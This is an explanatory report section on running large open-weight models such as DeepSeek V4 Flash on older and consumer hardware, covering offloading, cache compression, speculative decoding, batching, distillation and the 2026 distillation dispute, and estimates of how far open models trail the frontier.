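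The experts need about 147 GB of system memory, far more than most gaming PCs have. Yang and colleagues used a rented server with 180 GB and limited its CPU threads to imitate a desktop. 0dev's *Running DeepSeek V4-Flash 284B MoE on Budget Quad-Xeon and Dual RTX 3090* describes a used server with two gaming cards from 2020, and MindStudio tested one such card. The last row of the table, from *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), describes a server with enough accelerator memory to hold the whole model.

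| Machine running V4 Flash | Accelerator memory | Tokens/s, one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090, rest in system memory | 24 GB | 10–11 | MindStudio |
| One RTX 4090D, rest in system memory | 24 GB | about 20 | Guo |
| One RTX 5090, rest in system memory | 32 GB | 22–25 | Yang and colleagues |
| Two RTX 3090s in a used four-processor server | 48 GB | 33 | 0dev |
| Four RTX 4090Ds, rest in system memory | 96 GB | about 39 | Guo |
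| Four AMD MI250 accelerators, no offloading | 512 GB | 89 | *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* |

Offloading is slowest when the model reads a prompt. One token needs six experts per layer, but the thousands of tokens in a long prompt together need nearly all 256. Copying the full set to the card takes about two seconds on an RTX 5090, five on an RTX 4090 or 3090, and ten or more on many laptops. In the *FreeToken* tests, the paper's own program always produced its first token in under 44 seconds, while each rival program took more than 150 seconds at least once. Some agent software times out before then.

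Agents run into this repeatedly, because each tool result is a new piece of prompt. In Guo's coding sessions a typical result added about 245 tokens, and results of about that size used 51 to 74% of all experts. But each expert missing from the cards served only three to five of those tokens, and copying an expert to the cards saves time only if it serves at least about 11. So Guo's program runs the missing experts on the CPU and the rest on the cards. On four cards, the typical wait after a tool result was 0.82 seconds, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 seconds for other programs.

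The experts can even stay on disk. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran V4.1 Flash this way on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. It ran at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second and took over five minutes to read a prompt of 3,764 tokens, so hardly anyone would want to use it that way.

Smaller models that fit on the card are an alternative to offloading. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that in May 2026 the dense Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index of model quality, while V4 Flash, which is ten times the size, scored 47. At 4 bits the Qwen model takes 15 GB, so an RTX 5090 could run it several times faster than V4 Flash with offloading. DeepSeek has since improved V4 Flash with further training, but a much larger model can still have only a small advantage.

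### Smaller caches and sparse attention

In a common recent design, each layer stores about 4 KB of KV cache per token. With 43 layers, that makes 176 KB per token, or 176 GB for a million-token text, which is more than the size of V4 Flash's weights.

V4 Flash stores much less. Some of its layers merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A scoring step that takes little compute then selects the merged entries most relevant to the new token, and the model attends only to those. This method, called sparse attention, reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens in full. The serving program therefore has to manage separate stores for the recent tokens and for each level of compression (LMSYS, 2026).

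According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs at a million tokens. The report puts the V4 models' cache at about 2% of the common design's, which would be roughly 3.5 GB for a million tokens. Helix gives 890 bytes per token for V4.1 Flash, or less than 1 GB for the same length. Unlike quantization, this compression can't be added to other models after they are downloaded, because a model has to learn to work with merged entries during training.

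Compressed caches are also harder to edit. Agent programs often delete old tool outputs from the conversation, and a merged summary that covers deleted text is no longer valid. The program then has to return to the last state saved before the edit and reprocess the remaining text from there. *FreeToken* saves states at the boundaries between messages and tool calls, where such edits usually start.

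Long contexts still use up memory and time on small machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that decoding on Apple laptops slows by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens, and that the larger sparse models are only marginally usable beyond 64,000. *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026) notes that with offloading, the cache takes up space on the graphics card that experts could use. Each gigabyte of cache displaces about 75 of V4 Flash's experts, so more reads go to system memory.

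### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. In the simplest version, the large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with and puts its own token there. The output is as good as the large model's own, because every token has to pass the check. If the draft model makes k guesses and each is right with probability p, then on average:

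tokens gained per pass = (1 − p^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − p)

The draft component built into V4.1 Flash guesses five tokens at a time, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page. A pass yields an average of 3.7 tokens if 80% of the guesses are right and 2 if half are.

A dense model turns most of that into speed, because it reads its weights once per pass however many tokens it checks. A sparse model gains less, because the tokens may need different experts. In the worst case, where no two tokens share an expert, V4 Flash would read about 27 GB to check five guesses, compared with 10 GB for one token. It would then run only about 1.4 times as fast at 80% accuracy, and slower than without drafting at 50%. In practice neighbouring tokens share many experts, so the gain should be larger.

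Price, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark*, replaced V4 Flash's built-in drafting method with a newer one from DeepSeek and got 1.15 to 1.25 times the speed for a single user. Because the baseline already used drafting, the gain over no drafting should be larger. The newer draft module increases the file from 284 to 304 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, and it must fit in a small card's memory.

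Drafting uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. A chip serving many users at once has less idle capacity, so each wrong guess in a draft takes time from other users.

### Many users at once

Batching works less well for sparse models than for dense ones, at least in small batches, because different users' tokens need different experts. If V4 Flash's router spread its choices evenly, the share of experts in use for n users would be 1 − (1 − 6/256)^n. For 32 users that is 53%, so the chips would read about 85 GB per step, or 2.6 GB per user, compared with 10 GB for a single user. Memory traffic per token would therefore fall about fourfold, compared with 32-fold for a dense model.

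The measured gains from batching can still be large. The four MI250s, which date from 2021, produced 89 tokens per second for one user, 1,042 in total for 32 users and 1,327 for 64. From one user to 64, total output rose 15-fold while each user's speed fell to about 21 tokens per second. The rise in total output is larger than reduced memory traffic alone would explain, probably because batched requests also share the fixed delays of coordinating several chips.

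Batching helps much less on a machine that relies on offloading, because a batch needs more experts and most of them are in slow system memory. 0dev's server with two RTX 3090s went from 33 tokens per second for one user to 68 in total with batching. A single user at home gains nothing from batching unless they run several agents at once. Some coding agents do this by starting helper agents that work in parallel.

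### Dividing the work between chips

As the first section described, data centres can run prompt reading and answer writing on separate chips. In its example of an agent step, an A100 needed about 10 seconds to read and 9 to write, while a Rubin GPU needed a little under one second to read and one to write. If the Rubin GPU only reads and A100s do the writing, the Rubin GPU can handle a bit more than twice as many steps. Without batching, about a dozen A100s would be needed to keep up with it. Each user waits longer for the answer, but the A100s do work that would otherwise have needed a second Rubin GPU.

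The reading chip has to send the cache to the writing chip. At 176 KB per token, the cache for 50,000 tokens is 8.8 GB, which takes about 0.2 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit network link. V4 Flash's compression cuts this to a few thousandths of a second, so ordinary network links are fast enough.

Splitting one model over many chips puts heavier demands on the network. When a large service spreads the experts of each layer across chips, every token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back at every layer. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of DeepSeek V3 on 128 H100s in which this traffic took about 60% of the time for a layer, and still took 32% after engineers overlapped it with computation. The paper's method sends only a compressed version of what has changed since an earlier layer. It raised throughput by 22.6% on a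 fast network and up to 2.38-fold on slow Ethernet, but the model's scores fell by 3.8 points on average across 18 tests.

Slower chips can use slower links, though. DeepSeek's engineers split the experts into small groups so a chip can compute on one group while it sends and receives data for others. This made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The engineers calculate that 1 GB/s of link speed is enough for about 6.1 TFLOPS when running the larger V4 Pro. By that rule, an A100, at 312 TFLOPS, needs only about 51 GB/s, roughly one 400-gigabit link. A Rubin GPU, at 17,500 TFLOPS, needs about 2,800 GB/s, close to the 3,000 GB/s its links provide.

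The rule works best for long prompts, where each transfer is large. When the chips generate answers, the messages between them are small, so the fixed delay of starting each one matters more. An old cluster can therefore process a lot of text in total but still be slow for each user.

### Which techniques narrow the gap

A technique narrows the gap between old and new chips if it relieves a shortage that only the old chip has. From the A100 to the Rubin GPU, arithmetic speed grew about three times as much as bandwidth, and memory capacity grew only 3.6-fold. A technique that leaves arithmetic as the bottleneck therefore favours the new chip, even if it speeds up both.

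| Technique | What it saves | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading | Accelerator memory | Cards too small for the model |
| Cache compression | Memory, and some bandwidth | Chips with little memory |
| Separate chips for reading and writing | Arithmetic on the writing chips | Owners of both old and new chips |
| Mixture-of-experts | Bandwidth and arithmetic per token | All chips that can hold the model, about equally |
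| Sparse attention | Arithmetic and bandwidth on long texts | All chips, about equally |
| Speculative decoding | Bandwidth, at some cost in arithmetic | All chips with arithmetic to spare |
| Batching | Bandwidth per user | The newest chips |

Offloading most clearly favors older and consumer chips, because it doesn't help a server that already holds the whole model in accelerator memory. The effect of mixture-of-experts on its own is less clear. It speeds up every chip by about the same factor, but it favors machines with the most memory, which can be old servers full of cheap system memory as easily as new accelerators.

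Batching widens the gap between older and newer chips. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a post by Umans, which serves the model on newer chips than DeepSeek can get, reports about 600 tokens per second for a single session and 95,000 for a full node. The MI250 server is about 7 times slower for one user and about 70 times slower at full load. The tests differ in software and workload, so the exact ratios mean little, but a wider gap at full load is expected when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. NVIDIA advertises a similar advantage for V4 Pro, claiming that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs delivers 30 times the performance per watt of the H200 at similar speeds per user.

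## Distillation: teaching a small model from a large one's outputs

Distillation produces a new, smaller model, whereas quantization and offloading make an existing model easier to run. A developer collects the outputs of a large model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller one, called the student, to reproduce them.

The student can run on hardware that doesn't have enough memory for the teacher. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters and would take up about 335 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. One of its students has 32 billion parameters and fits on a gaming card at 4 bits. The main reduction is in the memory capacity needed. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student reads nearly as much data per token as R1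 does.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its classic form. A model gives every possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = e^(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(z_j ÷ T) over all answers j

Here z_i is the score of answer i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a model that labels pictures is given a photo of a BMW and scores "BMW" 6, "garbage truck" 3 and "carrot" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 3 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

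The wrong answers carry information. The correct label only tells a student that the picture shows a BMW, while the teacher's probabilities also tell it that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. At T = 1 the small probabilities hardly affect training, so the method raises the temperature for both models. The student then learns to minimise this loss:

loss = w × T² × CE(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) × CE(correct answer, student at T = 1)

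CE(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −sum of p_i × log q_i, which is lowest when the student's probabilities q equal the target p. The weight w sets the balance between copying the teacher and giving the correct answer, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much more weight on the teacher. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the first term by a factor of about T², so that term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

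Their test on handwritten digits shows how much a small network can learn from a large one's probabilities. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one number that made it choose "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

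### Why text alone is enough

A language model's possible answers are the tokens that could come next, so the teacher produces a probability for each one at every position in the text. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text, but a student can still learn from it because the text is a random sample from those probabilities.

Suppose that after a certain phrase the teacher writes one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Ordinary training on text penalises the student by −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the word that came next. Averaged over many answers, the penalty approaches −(0.7 × log q₁ + 0.3 × log q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the student's probabilities for the two words. This is the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, and it is lowest when the student also gives the two words 70% and 30%. Each answer shows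 only one word at each position instead of the teacher's full list of probabilities, so the student needs more text to learn the same thing.

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) applied the idea to machine translation. The method trains a teacher, uses it to translate every sentence in the training set, and then trains the student on those translations as if they were correct. This keeps only the teacher's best guess for each sentence, but earlier results suggested that the teacher often assigns much of its probability to a single output.

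Text also has the advantage that a developer can discard bad answers. R1 solves problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 79.8% of attempts, but it solves 90% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who samples several answers and keeps the correct ones gets better examples than the teacher typically writes.

### Whose model the teacher is

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones. Because they have the weights, they can train the small model on the large model's full output probabilities, and can even train the two together. Meta trained some of its smaller Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one. OpenAI's "mini" models are also distilled from larger ones.

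A developer can also use someone else's open-weight model as the teacher. The developer needs enough hardware to run the teacher, but only while generating the training examples, and can skip this step if someone has already published examples. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT License and published the weights of its student models, which it had built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

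A developer that uses a rival's closed model as the teacher has to pay for its answers and sees only text, often without all of the teacher's reasoning. The developer needs no chips to run the teacher, which runs in the rival's data centre. Companies that sell access commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the output, and the 2026 dispute is about this kind of distillation.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

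The *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper describes the procedure in detail. DeepSeek's engineers gave an intermediate version of R1 a large set of prompts and sampled several answers to each. They checked the answers with a program or by having another model compare them with a reference answer, and kept only the correct ones. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. With general examples such as writing and translation, the set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. About half were mathematics, a quarter were code, and only 1.3% were science questions.

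The engineers then trained six open models on this text, going through it two or three times. (An Epoch AI article from 2026 describes the students as having seen R1's probabilities, but the paper describes only training on text.)

The scores in the table are from the paper. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so random guessing would score about 25. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

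| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
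| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within 10 points of its teacher on all three tests. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Skill at working through a problem seems to fit into a small model more easily than knowledge does.

Training the 32-billion-parameter student needed little computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so three passes over 4.3 billion tokens come to roughly 2.5 × 10^21 operations. At a third of its peak speed, one A100 would need about 6,700 hours, and 64 of them would need a little over four days.

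### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

In Epoch AI's list of models that could run on a gaming card, the 32-billion-parameter student scores 62 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 for Qwen2.5 32B, a model of the same size from four months earlier. Distillation may not explain all 15 points of the difference, because the older model did not reason at length before answering, and a model can learn to do that in other ways.

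In a fairer test, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This model scored 55.0 on GPQA, so roughly half of the 15 points were available without distillation. The teacher made a bigger difference on AIME, where the student scored 72.6 and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0. DeepSeek did not add reinforcement learning to its students, but the paper suggests that doing so could improve them substantially.

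Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. Epoch AI lists the 14-billion-parameter student at 48 on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reports 59.1 for the same model. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the gains discussed here.

A much smaller set of examples can also have a large effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 selected questions with worked reasoning. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 59.6 on GPQA Diamond according to Epoch AI, close to the student trained on 800 times as many examples. Separately from the distillation, the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

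The first version of s1 learned from reasoning by one of Google's Gemini models. Eleven days later, the team released s1.1-32B, which learned from R1's reasoning on the same questions and scored 63.6, 4 points higher. This is about as close as published results come to changing only the teacher. A thousand examples can't contain much science, so they probably taught the model to reason longer and more carefully with what it already knew.

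In May 2025, DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the reasoning of an updated R1. According to DeepSeek's description, quoted in LM Studio's *DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B* (2025), it matched a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024. Epoch AI gives it 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter student from January. In a comparison in AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1*, the new student beat the ordinary Qwen3 8B by 86.0% to 76.0% on AIME 2024 but scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond, at 61.1% to 62.0%. Alibaba's improvements to its own model, rather than distillation, therefore explain why a model a quarter of the size could match the January student on GPQA.

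### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of training on the output of its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, which it said broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The table's third column is a rough estimate that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure from AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Epoch AI also uses.

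| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents and tool use |

By this estimate, MiniMax collected about 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the R1 students, while DeepSeek collected about a third of the amount used for those students. These volumes are a poor guide to how much the models improved. A small number of exchanges could matter a lot if a developer used Claude to grade its model's answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did.

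Anthropic's post calls distillation itself "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the accusation as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

US companies continued to make such accusations through the autumn. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported growing concern in the industry and the US government. The Chinese government replied that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. At the end of September, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

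The evidence comes from Chinese sources as well as from the accusers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones.

According to DeepSeek's R1 paper, the company trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by OpenAI's models. The company acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Any developer that trains on recent web pages has this problem to some extent.

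DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning could produce reasoning in a model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. This supports DeepSeek's claim that reasoning can emerge without a teacher, but the score is far below R1's 79.8%, so it doesn't show how much R1's reasoning depends on the text used to train its base model. The paper was published before Anthropic's accusation and does not address the use of Claude.

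Other evidence about which models were trained on others' outputs is weaker. Some analysts compare how often models use particular words and phrases, and one comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions this comparison but gives it little weight, partly because its author had also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

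Reuters notes that wider distillation could undercut chip export controls, since Chinese developers can build on the abilities of American models. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls but thinks it is also a reason to keep them. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese laboratories' progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

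That last point is only partly convincing. One pass over 130 billion tokens for a model with 32 billion active parameters would take 1,000 A100s about three days, which is little compute for a company that trains its own large models. Chips matter more before and after distillation, because a developer needs a strong base model for the student and usually a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards.

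### How much distillation narrows the gap

In an article, Epoch AI tries to estimate how far distillation can make up for an approximately tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The R1 students provide the most direct evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a Qwen model trained on R1's answers did as well as an ordinary Qwen model that used several times more computing in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the difference in computing was a hundredfold or more. The two results are so far apart that neither test seems to give a reliable figure for general ability.

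Epoch AI looked for distilled models that had kept most of their ability across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model, did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, although the smaller one does noticeably worse on some tests.

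This is the basis for the article's "weak" guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The estimate is rough because one of its measures is the amount of text and another is the number of parameters, and neither translates directly into computing power. Distillation mostly helps the developer that is behind, while new algorithms help everyone who learns of them, including the leaders. A later section covers other ways for smaller laboratories to keep up.

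Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he writes that distillation helps open-weight models keep pace on the main benchmarks, though perhaps only a little. He thinks they remain well behind closed models at working reliably as agents in varied situations. If he is right, benchmark scores overstate how much of a teacher's ability a student acquires.

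### Where students fall short

Smaller students keep less of their teacher's ability, and they lose knowledge before technique. An Epoch AI author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep its broad range of abilities. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student has about a 25th of R1's active parameters. It scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME math problems and did little better than guessing on GPQA science questions.

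Training on text also teaches a student less about unfamiliar cases than training on probabilities does. The digit network could recognise 3s without having trained on any because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about 3s. Text contains only what the teacher wrote, so a developer who buys answers from a closed service has to choose prompts that cover everything the student should be able to do.

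Long tasks are harder still. Nearly all of the R1 examples consist of one question and one answer, which, according to the paper, may limit how well the model handles longer conversations. An agent's task can take 150 steps, each depending on the ones before. A student trained only on successful examples may respond badly after its own mistakes, because the teacher's examples don't include the situations those mistakes lead to. If the student had a 1% chance of entering such a situation at each step, it would avoid this for all 150 steps only 22% of the time.

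Reinforcement learning helps with this, since the model practises on its own attempts, including the bad ones. The developer must build many practice tasks and run the model on them many times, which takes chips. A teacher can help by writing the tasks and grading the results. Anthropic says some of the prompts it detected aimed to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

A student model also depends on access to its teacher. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a laboratory keeps its best model private, or shares it only with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026, competitors can learn only from the models it does release (rules on access come later in the report).

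Distillation also requires a trained teacher. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total, roughly 1,600 times as many as the 32-billion-parameter student needed to train on R1's answers. The last stages, after DeepSeek had trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, of which only 5,000 went into producing the examples. The student also relied on another large training run, in which Alibaba produced the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from.

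## How long frontier capability takes to reach older and consumer hardware

Published estimates of how far cheaper hardware trails the frontier range from about two months to about a year. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things under the same name.

The open-model lag is the time it takes the best open-weight models of any size to match the best closed ones. It shows when people outside the leading companies can download a capability, but running the model may require a rack of new data-centre chips. The one-GPU lag is the same delay for models small enough to fit on a single gaming card. A third measure tracks the best model that can run on a given machine from year to year. It shows how much an existing computer gains from better models, but calculating a lag also requires comparing those gains with the frontier's progress over the same period.

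### Open models of any size

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released by then and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. That date was four months earlier on average.

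The estimated lag depends heavily on the test for whether an open model has caught up. The researchers refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits, so a model with an uncertain score could count as level even if its main score was lower. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 at its release in January 2026, just under the 150.0 of GPT-5 from the previous August, so under the stricter rule it started nearly six months behind.

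*How far behind are open models?*, by Ihle and co-authors, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The paper uses a simpler method. On each benchmark, Ihle and co-authors set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The estimates are based on about 110 such crossings.

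A public benchmark's questions are online, so they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train on very similar tasks. Private questions are much harder to prepare for. The difference between the two figures suggests that developers of open models tune them to public tests more than developers of closed models do. Epoch AI thinks its own four-month figure is too short for the same reason.

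The private benchmarks may somewhat overstate the lag, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks. If that raised its models' scores, closed models would appear to have crossed the thresholds earlier than they really did. The public benchmark data are also uneven, because developers reported many of the older scores themselves.

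### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that V4 Pro, the larger counterpart of V4 Flash, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The method comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

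chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The eight-month figure comes from V4 Pro's ability being close to GPT-5's.

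The table gives the scores of three of the models on each benchmark, as the percentage of tasks solved. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, two months before V4 Pro came out.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
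| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

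On the last six benchmarks, V4 Pro stayed within 5 points of Opus 4.6 and beat it on four. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the first three, which accounts for most of the eight-month lag. DeepSeek's technical report does not feature any of those three. The tests it does feature put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months.

CAISI's choice of tests seems fairer, because it committed to the list before seeing results and two of the three decisive tests are hard to train on. The estimate still has weak points. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of it in this round. V4 Pro attempted only part of the hacking benchmark, and CAISI estimated the rest of its score with the same statistical model. Nobody outside the agency can rerun PortBench. The models also worked under fixed token budgets with a simple agent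 program, and CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also has a political interest in how large the gap is. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI's later results do not suggest that it is determined to find a large gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

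CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 GPUs, and GLM-5.2 on those and the newer B300. The eight-month figure therefore applies to people with good data-centre chips, and doesn't measure how well either model runs on an A100 or an Ascend.

### Other estimates for open models

Estimates of the lag can differ widely for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), matched each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model to reach its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. By that measure V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. The index draws largely on well-known tests, so the difference is about what one would expect if public benchmarks overstate how capable open models are.

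Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had an even wider range of results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking of front-end coding, which would mean no lag. British and American government testers tried it on cyber tasks a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It also never produced an exploit that let an attacker run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of 41 vulnerabilities. The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

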